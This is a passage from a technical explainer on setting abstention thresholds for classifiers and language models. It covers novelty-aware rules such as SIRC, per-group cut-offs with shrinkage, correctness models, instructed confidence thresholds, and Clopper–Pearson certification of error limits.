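A developer can rarely measure ρ, because most outliers are inputs that nobody thought to collect. Narasimhan and colleagues therefore propose a plug-in rule that estimates p with the classifier's top probability and ρ with a novelty score. They prove that this rule's loss exceeds that of the best possible rule by at most a fixed multiple of the average errors in the two estimates.

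Their simplest version needs only familiar data. An image classifier turns a picture into a long list of numbers, called features, before it picks a category. One novelty score is based on the total size of these numbers, which tends to be smaller for outliers. The other, the residual, measures how much of the list lies outside the directions in which familiar inputs usually vary. Neither score was designed to estimate a ratio of densities.

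Another version also uses unlabelled inputs from live traffic. The developer trains a model to tell familiar inputs from live traffic, and its output gives an estimate of m, the density of an input in live traffic divided by its density among familiar inputs. If a share π of the traffic is familiar, then

m = π + (1 − π) × ρ, which rearranges to ρ = (m − π)/(1 − π).

With π = 0.9 and m = 1.3, ρ is 4. For an input that is certainly familiar, ρ is 0 and m equals π, so a small set of such inputs is enough to estimate π. ρ is sensitive to this estimate, and if π were 0.8, the same m would give a ρ of only 2.5.

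An earlier method, SIRC, multiplies where the plug-in rule adds. It comes from Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*. In its version for the top probability p, the system accepts when

(1 − p) × (1 + e^(−b(s − a))) ≤ d,

where s is a score that is higher for more familiar inputs, d is the limit that the user chooses, and a and b are constants. Xia and Bouganis set a to three standard deviations below the average s of familiar inputs, and b to one divided by the standard deviation. With d = 0.125, the cut-off on p moves like this:

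| Familiarity score s | Multiplier on 1 − p | Cut-off on p |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.05 | 0.881 |
| 3 standard deviations below | 2.00 | 0.938 |
| 4 standard deviations below | 3.72 | 0.966 |
| 5 standard deviations below | 8.39 | 0.985 |

SIRC's cut-off gets close to 1 but never reaches it. If p is 1, 1 − p is zero and the multiplier has no effect, so SIRC accepts the answer however strange the input is. The plug-in rule can reject that answer because it adds a separate penalty for novelty. Narasimhan and colleagues point out that SIRC can be suboptimal because the best rule has a different form.

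SIRC's cut-off hardly moves until an input looks very unusual, which also has an advantage. If a poor novelty score rates outliers as ordinary, the decisions stay close to those based on the top probability alone.

### Good and bad novelty scores

A score that detects outliers may be poor at detecting errors. Xia and Bouganis trained a ResNet-50 network on 200 of ImageNet's categories, where it was wrong 19% of the time. The top probability had an AUROC of 0.904 for separating right from wrong answers on familiar images. Two outlier scores, feature size and residual, each had an AUROC of 0.48, which is no better than guessing.

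Energy, a popular outlier detector that combines all the raw outputs, reached only 0.82. On one collection of nature photographs it detected outliers better than the top probability did, but mainly because it gave higher scores to familiar images that the network got wrong. This helps in outlier detection, where the aim is to keep every familiar image, but hurts in selective prediction, where those wrong answers should go to review.

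Novelty scores can also work well on one kind of outlier and badly on another. ViM is a detector that combines energy with the residual. With the cut-off set to accept 95% of the right answers, it let through 0.3% of images of random noise, compared with 57% for the top probability. But it let through 80% of photographs from categories similar to the 200 known ones, compared with 60% for the top probability, so testing ViM only on noise would give a very misleading impression of it.

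SIRC was more consistent. It separated right answers from most kinds of outlier better than the top probability did, and its AUROC for detecting errors on familiar inputs fell by less than 0.002. On colonoscopy images, the residual did worse than guessing. ViM let through about 30 percentage points more of these images than energy alone, while adding the residual through SIRC increased the share let through by less than one point.

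Narasimhan and colleagues compared the plug-in rules with SIRC and the top probability, first on CIFAR-100. Outliers made up half of each test set, and accepting one counted three times as much as a wrong answer to a familiar image. They measured the average loss per accepted image over all levels of abstention. The three plug-in rules, each tested on five collections of outliers, had a lower loss than the top probability in 14 of 15 comparisons.

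The exception shows how much the plug-in rule depends on the novelty score. The residual detected photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.963, and the rule based on it reduced the loss from 0.318 to 0.204. On photographs of textures, the residual's AUROC was 0.432, worse than guessing, and the rule raised the loss from 0.350 to 0.461.

Live traffic helped when it contained the same kind of outliers as the test set. In one test where these outliers made up 10% of the unlabelled sample, the plug-in rule that learned from the sample beat the top probability on all seven collections and had the lowest loss of all methods on five. When the outliers in training and testing differed, the versions that used only familiar data often did better.

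On ImageNet, where no method had seen any outliers in training, the results were mixed:

| Outliers | Top probability | Plug-in, feature size | Plug-in, residual | SIRC, feature size | SIRC, residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes (Places) | 0.227 | 0.261 | 0.191 | 0.222 | 0.211 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 0.234 | 0.257 | 0.170 | 0.229 | 0.198 |
| Faces | 0.241 | 0.337 | 0.145 | 0.248 | 0.178 |
| Colorectal tissue | 0.218 | 0.283 | 0.149 | 0.220 | 0.161 |
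| Nature photographs | 0.195 | 0.219 | 0.162 | 0.196 | 0.175 |
| Textures | 0.220 | 0.270 | 0.252 | 0.226 | 0.219 |
| OpenImages-O | 0.203 | 0.222 | 0.215 | 0.200 | 0.201 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.325 | 0.333 | 0.378 | 0.313 | 0.327 |

The plug-in rule with the residual did better than the top probability on five of the eight collections and worse on three. With feature size, it did worse on all eight. The effect of this choice is clearest for faces, where the residual reduced the loss by 0.096 and feature size increased it by the same amount. SIRC changed the loss less, reducing it by at most 0.063 and increasing it by at most 0.007. Narasimhan and colleagues acknowledge that their rules often do worse than SIRC when both use the same inaccurate estimates of ρ.

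A company that can't test its novelty score on realistic outliers therefore has good reason to prefer a method like SIRC, or to leave the threshold alone. Most companies would also probably benefit less than these tests suggest, because half of the test inputs were outliers. Xia and Bouganis varied the share of outliers and found that the top probability alone was best when errors on familiar images made up most of the loss. The benefit also depends on how harmful it is to accept an outlier. For house numbers on CIFAR-100, the plug-in rule with feature size reduced the loss from 0.261 to 0.237 when an accepted outlier was only as bad as any other error, and from 0.350 to 0.207 when it was nine times as bad.

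### Unfamiliar inputs that have a right answer

Most of a company's unfamiliar inputs, such as invoices in a new layout, may not be outliers in this strict sense. Liang and colleagues distinguish such inputs from those with no valid label, and argue that a system should reject likely errors of every kind instead of detecting outliers. Even a perfect outlier detector would miss errors on familiar inputs, and real detectors also reject some familiar inputs that the system would have got right.

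The rule for outliers is easy to adapt. Let r be the chance that the system is right if the input is unfamiliar. The overall chance of a right answer is then an average of p and r, weighted by how likely the input is to be familiar or unfamiliar. In the earlier example, with one unfamiliar input in eight and errors as bad as eight reviews, the cut-off on p becomes

0.875 + (ρ/7) × (0.875 − r).

| Chance of being right on unfamiliar inputs (r) | Cut-off at ρ = 0.5 | Cut-off at ρ = 0.8 | Cut-off at ρ = 2 |
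|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.938 | 0.975 | None, everything goes to review |
| 0.6 | 0.895 | 0.906 | 0.954 |
| 0.8 | 0.880 | 0.884 | 0.896 |
| 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

If the system reads 80% of new layouts correctly, the threshold should hardly rise. A company that treated every new layout as an outlier would send many correct answers to review.

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, choose between two hypotheses, that the answer is right and that it is wrong, instead of dividing inputs into familiar and unfamiliar. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics, the best score for this choice is the likelihood ratio, which is the density of such inputs among the system's right answers divided by their density among its wrong answers. For any given share of right answers rejected, a cut-off on this ratio lets through the fewest wrong ones.

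Ranking inputs by the likelihood ratio gives the same order as ranking them by the chance of being right. If a system is right on 80% of all inputs, the odds of a right answer are 4 to 1. If inputs like this one are three times as common among right answers as among wrong ones, the odds rise to 12 to 1, a chance of 92%. So the lemma leads to Chow's rule again, but with a different way to estimate the score.

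An ordinary nearest-neighbour novelty score measures how far an input's features are from those of familiar examples. Heng and Soh instead compare the input's distance from examples the classifier got right with its distance from examples the classifier got wrong. An input close to past errors gets a low score even if it looks familiar, so the method works much like a correctness model.

They tested this on ImageNet and on variants with the same categories but a different appearance, such as sketches, artistic renditions and damaged photographs. They used EVA and CLIP, a model that matches images to descriptions. They also tested DistilBERT, a small language model, on rating Amazon reviews from a changed mix of users. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better:

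| Score | CLIP, images | EVA, images | DistilBERT, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 8.4% | 5.4% | 13.9% |
| Distance to familiar examples | 9.8% | 5.6% | 21.3% |
| SIRC, feature size | 14.8% | 5.9% | 14.0% |
| Margin between the top two raw outputs | 5.7% | 4.1% | 14.1% |
| Distance to right and to wrong examples | 5.9% | 4.3% | 14.2% |
| Best combination | 5.0% | 3.9% | 13.6% |

Distance to familiar examples did worse than the top probability in all three tests. Distance was far more useful when used to compare right and wrong examples, and the best results came from combining this comparison with the raw outputs or the top probability. But most of the improvement on images came from the margin alone, which doesn't measure novelty separately. On reviews, the test closest to support tickets, even the best combination reduced the average error rate by only 0.3 percentage points.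 Choosing the best combination after seeing the results also slightly overstates its benefit.

SIRC did badly with CLIP even on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where its figure was 16.3%, compared with 9.1% for the top probability. So the robustness it showed in the earlier tests doesn't hold for every model.

The likelihood ratio covers any mixture of inputs in theory, but Heng and Soh estimated it from ordinary ImageNet training images, so it can help with new kinds of input only if the errors there resemble errors on familiar ones. It also needs labelled examples. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, CLIP's figure was 4.8% with the margin alone. Adding the distances barely improved it with about one labelled image per category, but reduced it to 4.6% with about ten and to 4.0% with all the training images.

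## How is a varying threshold set?

A developer normally sets a varying threshold using a calibration set, a set of labelled cases kept out of training. The simplest version is a table with one cut-off for each class or group. A correctness model uses similar data to correct the score instead, which has the same effect as varying the threshold, as explained above. If the system is a language model, the developer can also state the required confidence in the prompt. This requires no labelled data, but the developer needs some to check whether the model applies the stated threshold.

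### One cut-off per class or group

To fill in a table of cut-offs, the developer needs labelled cases from every class or group and the system's score for each case. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, by Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, describes a classic method that uses one cut-off for each class a classifier can predict.

The argument for a separate cut-off for each class starts with two classes that overlap. For tickets that could be either billing or technical, a support desk's classifier might overstate the probability of billing and understate the probability of technical. A single cut-off then accepts some billing answers that a person should check and sends some technical answers to review even though they are reliable enough to use. Raising the cut-off reduces the first mistake but makes the second worse. A higher cut-off for billing and a lower one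 for technical can correct both.

The paper reports a proof that, for any share of cases sent to review, some set of class cut-offs is at least as accurate as a single one. This is a weak promise, because equal cut-offs are one such set. The difficulty lies in finding a better one, and the paper proposes a step-by-step search:

1. Start with every cut-off so low that the system accepts everything.
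2. For each class, try raising the cut-off by 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 0.2. Record how much the accuracy of the accepted answers rises and how many more cases go to review.
3. Make the change that gains the most accuracy per extra review, as long as the total stays within the review budget.
4. Repeat until no change within the budget improves accuracy.

For example, suppose the desk accepts the predicted department for all 1,000 labelled tickets, and 100 of the predictions are wrong. Raising the billing cut-off would send 20 tickets to review, eight of them wrong, and increase accuracy on the accepted tickets from 90% to 90.6%. Raising the technical cut-off would send 30, six of them wrong, and increase accuracy to 90.3%. The search raises the billing cut-off because that gains about three times as much accuracy per review. It also tries large increases, because a small one may send only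 correct predictions to review when a cluster of errors has slightly higher confidence. The search may still miss the best set of cut-offs.

Fumera and his co-authors tested the search on aerial and radar images of farmland near Feltwell in England. Two classifiers, a nearest-neighbour method and a small neural network, assigned each pixel to one of five classes, such as potatoes or bare soil. Separate cut-offs for each class gave higher accuracy than a single cut-off at review rates of up to 20%. However, the researchers chose the cut-offs on the same 5,820 pixels they used to measure accuracy. Five adjustable cut-offs can fit chance patterns in the test data better than one can, so some of the gain may not carry over to new data.

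### Why small groups need help

This problem gets worse as groups get smaller. Suppose a group has 40 accepted answers in the calibration set and a true error rate of 5%. The chance that none of the 40 is wrong is 0.95^40, or about 13%. With 20 such groups, two or three will probably look perfect, and the search will not raise their cut-offs. Groups also shrink quickly when a developer combines features. Ten suppliers, five document types and three levels of scan quality make 150 groups, so 3,000 labelled documents average 20 per group.

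*Rejection Strategies for Handwritten Word Recognition* (Koerich, 2004) tested class-dependent thresholds on a system that read city names on envelopes. The system chose from about 80,000 names but had only 12,023 training examples, so at least 85% of the names had no example. The class-dependent thresholds did poorly, which Koerich attributed to names that were missing or rare in the training data. The best rule rejected a word when the probabilities of the top two candidates were too close, which requires no data about individual cities. Rejecting 30% of the words this way raised accuracy on the accepted words from about 78% to 94%.

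According to *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), if the cut-off is fixed in advance and n answers are accepted, the chance that the measured error rate differs from the true rate by more than ε is at most 2 × e^(−2nε²). With 100 accepted answers, this guarantees only that the measured rate is within about 14 percentage points of the true one, with 95% confidence. The formula overstates the uncertainty when errors are rare, but more exact methods also leave wide margins. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026), a study of image classification, reports a group's error rate only if the model answered at least 25 images from that group, and adds a Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion. Even with no errors in 25 answers, that interval reaches up to 13%.

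One remedy is to pull each group's cut-off towards the global one, and to pull harder when the group is small. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) uses

group cut-off = w × (own cut-off) + (1 − w) × (global cut-off), with w = n/(n + λ),

where n is the number of calibration cases in the group and λ is a constant, set to 50 in the paper. If a group's own data suggest 0.99 and the global cut-off is 0.95, the result is 0.957 with 10 cases, 0.970 with 50 and 0.986 with 450.

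λ should be small when the groups' ideal cut-offs differ widely and large when the groups' own estimates are noisy. Suppose a group's own estimate has variance σ²/n, and the group's ideal cut-off differs from the global one by b. If the global cut-off is known exactly, the expected squared error of the blend is w² × σ²/n + (1 − w)² × b². This is smallest when w = n/(n + σ²/b²), so the best λ is σ²/b².

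*SKILL.nb* (2026), which sets thresholds for the steps of automated workflows, uses the same weights and notes that they make a minimum group size unnecessary. It describes its procedure as aiming for reproducibility rather than a guarantee. The lack of a guarantee matters because a small group that needs a cut-off of 0.99 will get one close to 0.95 until enough labelled cases arrive.

A company that has promised an error limit for each group may prefer a threshold that is too strict to one that is too loose. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) arranges questions in nested groups and applies the strictest threshold available for each question. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions grouped by difficulty, violations of the error limit fell from 9–11% to zero, but the models answered 22 to 37 percentage points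 fewer questions than with a global threshold. Part of this drop occurred because groups without a reliable threshold of their own had to share one based on the harder questions left over.

### A correctness model with difficulty scores

A correctness model can share information between groups. If blurred scans cause errors for every supplier, the model can learn this from all the suppliers' cases together. Training it requires labelled cases that the first model was not trained on, a record of whether the first model answered each one correctly, and features that will also be available when the system is in use.

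The correctness model of Kamath and colleagues learned from yes-or-no labels. Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2020), in *Towards Improving Selective Prediction Ability of NLP Systems*, replaced these with graded labels that also reflect how difficult each case is. After every round of training, they tested the model on each labelled case and recorded the probability it gave to the right answer. The difficulty score is 1 minus the average of these probabilities, so a case that the model gets right from the start counts as easy. For probabilities of 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95, the average is 0.75 and the difficulty is 0.25.

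Let s be this average and p the model's final top probability. The correctness model learns to predict a target:

- for a right answer, 0.5 + max(s, p)/2
- for a wrong answer, 0.5 − min(s, p)/2

The correctness model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Its inputs were the top probability, the predicted label, the lengths of the two sentences, their similarity, the number of words they share, and whether they contain negations or numbers. The model doesn't need a difficulty score for new inputs, which can't be computed without the right answer.

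The targets are not probabilities that an answer is right. Suppose the model is right on half of a set of similar inputs, and the targets are 0.95 for the right answers and 0.45 for the wrong ones. The correctness model will learn to predict about 0.70 for these inputs, rather than 0.50. Its output may rank inputs well, but a company would have to recalibrate it before applying Chow's cut-off.

Varshney and his co-authors trained BERT on two tasks and compared areas under the risk-coverage curve. SNLI, MNLI and the Stress Test ask whether one sentence follows from another, while MRPC and QQP ask whether two sentences mean the same. The last two columns give the improvement over the top probability, relative to the lowest area possible:

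| Test data | Area with top probability | Gain, yes-or-no labels | Gain, graded labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (familiar) | 2.8% | 9.0% | 15.8% |
| MNLI (unfamiliar) | 14.2% | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| Stress Test (unfamiliar) | 31.6% | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| MRPC (familiar) | 6.1% | −0.8% | 6.2% |
| QQP (unfamiliar) | 40.5% | 2.0% | 13.9% |

The gains are smaller in absolute terms than the percentages suggest. On SNLI, a 15.8% gain amounts to at most 0.4 percentage points of average error. On QQP, the gain could be as much as 5.6 points, but the error rate remained very high. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty, because the model with graded labels had more features than the one with yes-or-no labels. The paper reports that labels combining difficulty and top probability worked better than labels based on either alone, but gives no figures.

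### Abstaining when the confidence is unreliable

In *Calibrated Selective Classification*, Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) wanted the accepted answers to have accurate probabilities, even if those probabilities were low. This matters when a person will use the probability itself. If a patient has a 30% chance of developing lung cancer, the prediction "no cancer" is probably right, but a doctor needs to know about the 30% risk.

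Their second model, called a selector, therefore accepts an input when it expects the first model's confidence to be accurate. Its features include the confidence, the predicted class and several novelty scores, such as the distance to the nearest training examples. To prepare it for unfamiliar inputs, the developer trains it on altered copies of the data:

1. Apply randomly chosen changes to the labelled data, such as rotating images or altering their contrast.
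2. Measure how badly calibrated the accepted answers are on each altered copy.
3. Adjust the selector to reduce this error, if desired only on the copies where it is worst.
4. Once training ends, set the selector's cut-off on unlabelled data, from live use if possible, so that it accepts the desired share of inputs.

The last step needs little data. With 2,000 unlabelled inputs, coverage has less than a 3% chance of falling more than three percentage points below the target, if later inputs come from the same source.

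Fisch and colleagues tested the selector on photographs with kinds of damage absent from its training data, and on 1,337 lung scans from a hospital whose patients differed from those in the training data. The method reduced the calibration error of accepted answers by 18 to 25% compared with standard methods such as selecting by confidence. Selecting by some novelty scores alone made calibration worse than accepting every answer. On the lung scans, selecting by confidence also disproportionately rejected patients who later developed cancer, and the selector did so to a lesser extent.

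For a company that only wants to avoid costly errors, correcting inaccurate scores is usually better than rejecting the inputs that receive them. In one of the paper's examples, the model's confidence is accurate for one kind of input and too low by a fixed amount for another. The selector reaches perfect calibration by rejecting the second kind, but adding the missing amount to the score would achieve the same without rejecting anything. Selective calibration is more useful when nobody knows how to correct the score and someone will rely on that score. The method depends on artificial changes that resemble the real ones, and these are harder to invent for invoices or tickets than for photographs.

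### Do these methods beat the top probability?

The 2022 comparison by Varshney and colleagues found that no method consistently beat the top probability, which gives little reason to expect much from a correctness model. The comparison left out the difficulty method but included a correctness model with graded labels based on the top probability alone. It also included Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same input many times with random parts of the network switched off and combines the results. On the sentence-inference tasks, dropout reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve by only 0.28 percentage points on familiar data. On deliberately tricky pairs of sentences in the duplicate-detection task, it increased the area by about 1.75 points.

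No method did best on every task. Dropout was the best at detecting duplicate questions but did not do well at sentence inference. A correctness model that read the whole text, rather than a few chosen features, did worse than using the top probability in nearly every test. The researchers suggest this is because the texts a model gets right look too much like those it gets wrong, whereas features such as the predicted label are more directly related to likely errors.

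These BERT results are dated, and newer correctness models can use much more information from inside a language model. The classifier in *LLM Microscope* (2025) receives the question, the answer and the model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes while answering. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses only the sequence of the model's confidence values as it works through a problem. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trains a language model to predict whether another, named model is right. In one version, the predictor receives only the question, so its prediction is a score of how difficult the question is for the named model, available before that model has answered.

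Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compared several scores on three open language models and three collections of factual questions. The baseline was the average log-probability of the words in the answer. The alternatives were:

- P(True), the probability that the model gives to its own answer being true
- semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ
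- a probe, which is a small correctness model trained on internal activations

All three had a higher AUROC and a lower area under the risk-coverage curve than the baseline in all nine combinations of model and collection. The probe was the most consistent, though semantic entropy was sometimes better.

This improvement is clearer than any in the 2022 comparison, but the baseline was also weaker. The probability of a written answer depends partly on how many ways there are to phrase it, a problem that doesn't arise when a classifier chooses among three labels. A developer whose system assigns tickets to fixed departments should therefore still consider the top probability a serious alternative.

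### Telling a language model how sure it must be

A developer can write a language model's threshold into the prompt, for example "answer only if you are more than 90% sure". *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow such instructions, using 1,000 factual questions with four options each.

Each model first answered every question without the option to abstain, and its confidence was recorded and calibrated on 1,000 other questions. It was then given the same questions with an instruction to abstain if its confidence was below a threshold, which varied from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. Difficulty was measured separately from confidence, by running GPT-4o 20 times on each question with the options in different orders and counting how often it was right.

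In a statistical model of GPT-4o's decisions, confidence and the instructed threshold had almost equal standardised effects (1.09 and 1.03), while difficulty had an effect of only 0.05. GPT-4o therefore abstained more on hard questions mainly because it was less confident about them, and difficulty itself barely made it stricter. An experiment with Gemma 3 supports the view that confidence causes the decision to abstain. When the researchers altered its internal activations to raise or lower its confidence, its abstention rate ranged from 7.0% to 66.5%.

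GPT-4o responded to the threshold but did not apply it accurately. According to the fitted model, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when

instructed threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6,

with both in percent. Solving for confidence gives this table:

| Instructed threshold | Confidence at which GPT-4o answers half the time |
|---|---|
| 20% | 65% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 70% | 93% |
| 80% | 99% |
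| 90% | Above 100%, so it usually abstains |

GPT-4o was thus much more cautious than instructed. The change from answering to abstaining was also gradual. When the instructed threshold was 31 points above the break-even value, it still answered about a quarter of the time.

The multiplier on confidence differed between models, at 1.80 for GPT-4o, 1.49 for Qwen, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma. The prompt's wording also affected how often a model abstained. With GPT-4o's prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, so Kumaran and colleagues tested 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%, and the researchers used the one with the highest abstention rate. A company that relies on an instructed threshold would therefore have to measure its effect again for each model and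 each prompt.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave models a penalty for errors instead of a threshold. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost λ points, and abstaining earned nothing. Answering is worthwhile if the chance c of being right satisfies

c − (1 − c) × λ ≥ 0, which rearranges to c ≥ λ/(1 + λ).

Under Chow's rule, the cut-off is 0.91 for a penalty of 10 and 0.99 for a penalty of 100. The prompt stated the penalty but not the cut-off, so the models had to work it out.

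Ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, continued to answer almost all questions as the penalty rose to 100, and their stated confidence stayed about the same. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then applied the cut-off outside the model, by discarding answers whose stated confidence was below λ/(1 + λ). The table shows average scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, for penalties of 10 or more. The scores are divided by 1 + λ to make different penalties comparable:

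| Model | Model decides | Cut-off applied outside |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5 nano | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The external cut-off helped all ten models, but every score was still below the zero that a model would earn by never answering. The stated confidence was too high. For Gemini 3 Flash, it averaged 89%, with a calibration error of 0.499. The researchers deliberately left the confidence values uncorrected, so a company could probably do better by recalibrating them first.

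Recalibration cannot help if the stated confidence contains no information about individual answers. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six language models tried to identify a teenager's writing and stated how confident they were. For Claude Fable 5, the correlation between confidence and correctness was only 0.12. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o it was negative, so they tended to be more confident when they were wrong. DeepSeek V4 gave nearly the same confidence every time.

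The two experiments on instructions seem to conflict, since models adjusted to a threshold but not to a penalty. This may be because a penalty must first be converted into a threshold, but neither study tested that explanation, and they also used different models, questions and prompts. Most companies would be safer letting the model answer every question, obtaining a confidence score and applying the cut-off in ordinary code. The code then applies the cut-off exactly as the company set it, and changing it doesn't require a new prompt.

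### Training a model to abstain

A developer can also train a language model to say "I don't know". In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues asked whether such training makes a model better at choosing when to abstain, or only better at answering. They compared trained models with an external threshold on the original model, set so that both answered the same share of questions. At coverage c, the error rate is

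r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis,

where r₀ is the original model's error rate on all questions. G_ans is the net number of wrong answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of abstentions on questions that the original model got wrong.

Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. If the system abstains on 30 questions, 24 of which the model would have got wrong, 16 errors remain among 70 answers, an error rate of 22.9%. If training also corrects five of the remaining errors, the rate falls to 15.7%, even though the system is no better at choosing when to abstain.

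TruthRL, a leading method of this kind, rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and gives zero reward for abstaining. On average, 84.3% of its abstentions were on questions that the original model got wrong. The figure was 84.6% for an external threshold on semantic entropy and 59.5% for one on average log-probability. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers (G_ans averaged 5.1%).

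The researchers therefore trained models only to answer correctly, and then used a probe with an external threshold to decide when to abstain. This table gives average error rates at the coverage of each abstention-trained model, with the standard reward for TruthRL:

| Abstention training method | Its error rate | Original model with probe | Accuracy-trained model with probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
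| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The advantage over TruthRL was small and came from one of the three models, Qwen3-8B. On the other two, TruthRL was slightly better on average. All three were small models answering factual questions from memory, so the result may not hold for larger models or for tasks such as reading documents.

A company can move the external threshold at any time, which is a practical advantage. By contrast, retraining TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining changed its coverage by less than five percentage points in eight of nine cases. But training for accuracy often made the model's own confidence scores worse at detecting errors, particularly for Llama 3.1. The probe was less affected because the researchers trained a new one on each new version of the model.

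### A recipe for a correctness model

The recipe below produces a correctness model and checks whether it is worth using. It keeps all cases from one source, such as a supplier or customer, in the same part of the data. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* does the same with repeated attempts at one question, because a correctness model could otherwise do well by recognising the question. The labelled cases should include some from unusual sources, so the model can learn how the score changes on unfamiliar inputs.

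Step 4 uses isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases and maps each score to the share of answers with that score that are right. Step 4 also recalibrates the raw score this way, so that the comparison in step 5 tests whether the extra features help beyond recalibration alone.

```
GIVEN
  system(x)   returns an answer and a raw score for input x
  cases       labelled inputs that the system was not trained on,
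              each with its source and the right answer
  E, R        cost of a wrong answer, cost of a review

1. RECORD
   for each x in cases:
       answer, score = system(x)
       right[x] = 1 if answer is correct, otherwise 0
       features[x] = [score, gap to the second-best answer,
                      predicted label or field, input length,
                      input quality, novelty score]

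2. SPLIT the sources at random
   FIT = 50%, CALIBRATE = 25%, TEST = 25%

3. FIT
   model = random forest trained on FIT
           to predict right[x] from features[x]

4. CALIBRATE
   g = isotonic regression on CALIBRATE,
       from model(features[x]) to right[x]
   h = isotonic regression on CALIBRATE,
       from the raw score to right[x]

5. COMPARE on TEST
   cutoff = 1 - R/E
   cost(q) = E * (wrong answers with q >= cutoff)
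           + R * (cases with q < cutoff)
   cost_new = cost(q) with q = g(model(features[x]))
   cost_old = cost(q) with q = h(raw score)
   draw the TEST sources again 1,000 times, with replacement,
       and recompute both costs each time
   if cost_new < cost_old in at least 950 draws:
       use the correctness model
   otherwise:
       use h(raw score) and one global threshold

6. DECIDE for each new input x
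   answer, score = system(x)
   q = the corrected score chosen in step 5
   if q >= cutoff: use the answer
   otherwise: send x to a person

7. REPEAT steps 1 to 5 whenever the system changes.
   If only E or R changes, repeat step 5.
```

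## How can one check that the threshold keeps its promise?

An organisation that promises at most 1% errors among its automatic answers can only estimate the true error rate from a limited number of labelled cases. If it chooses the loosest threshold whose measured error rate meets the limit, that rate may only just meet it, and the true rate is then about as likely to be above 1% as below.

Brom and Weigang measured how often a chosen threshold's true error rate exceeds the target. They treated 2,000 labelled cases as the whole population, drew a calibration set from them at random, chose a threshold on it and computed that threshold's true error rate on all 2,000. They repeated this thousands of times for each of 190 combinations of model, data and target. In 147 of the 190, thresholds chosen by the error rate measured on the calibration set exceeded the target in clearly more than 5% of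 the draws.

### Certifying a threshold

A safer method replaces the measured error rate with an upper bound on the true one. Suppose the system accepts n calibration cases and k of its answers are wrong. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the error rate u at which k or fewer errors would have only a 5% chance of occurring. With no errors, that means

(1 − u)^n = 0.05, which rearranges to u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

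With 400 accepted cases and no errors, u is 0.75%, so the organisation can state with 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most 0.75%. The 95% means that at most one calibration set in 20 would give a bound that is too low.

This confidence applies to a single threshold chosen in advance. If a developer computes bounds for many thresholds and keeps the loosest one whose bound is within the limit, the choice favours thresholds whose error rates on the calibration set were low by chance. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) tests the hypothesis that each candidate threshold's error rate is above the limit, and corrects for the number of tests. For errors among accepted answers, the test rejects this hypothesis exactly when the threshold's Clopper–Pearson bound is within the limit.

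The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of thresholds. Fixed-sequence testing starts with the strictest threshold, moves to looser ones and stops at the first failure. Each test can use the full 5%, because the procedure breaks the promise only if it passes the first threshold whose true error rate is above the limit, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

The invented counts below show both corrections for a limit of 1%:

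| Cut-off | Accepted | Wrong | Measured rate | 95% bound | Bound corrected for five thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 400 | 0 | 0% | 0.75% | 1.14% |
| 0.98 | 850 | 2 | 0.24% | 0.74% | 0.99% |
| 0.97 | 1,200 | 6 | 0.50% | 0.98% | 1.21% |
| 0.96 | 1,500 | 12 | 0.80% | 1.29% | 1.52% |
| 0.95 | 1,700 | 17 | 1.00% | 1.50% | 1.72% |

The measured rate would allow a cut-off of 0.95. In fixed-sequence testing, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 pass but 0.96 fails, so the selected cut-off is 0.97. With the Bonferroni correction, only 0.98 passes. Fixed-sequence testing usually accepts more cases, but the developer must fix the order before looking at the errors. The sequence also has to start at a cut-off that accepts enough cases, because one that accepts only 200 fails even with no errors.

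A third option is to choose a threshold on one part of the labelled data and test only that threshold on another part, as in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026). This avoids the correction but leaves fewer cases for the final test.

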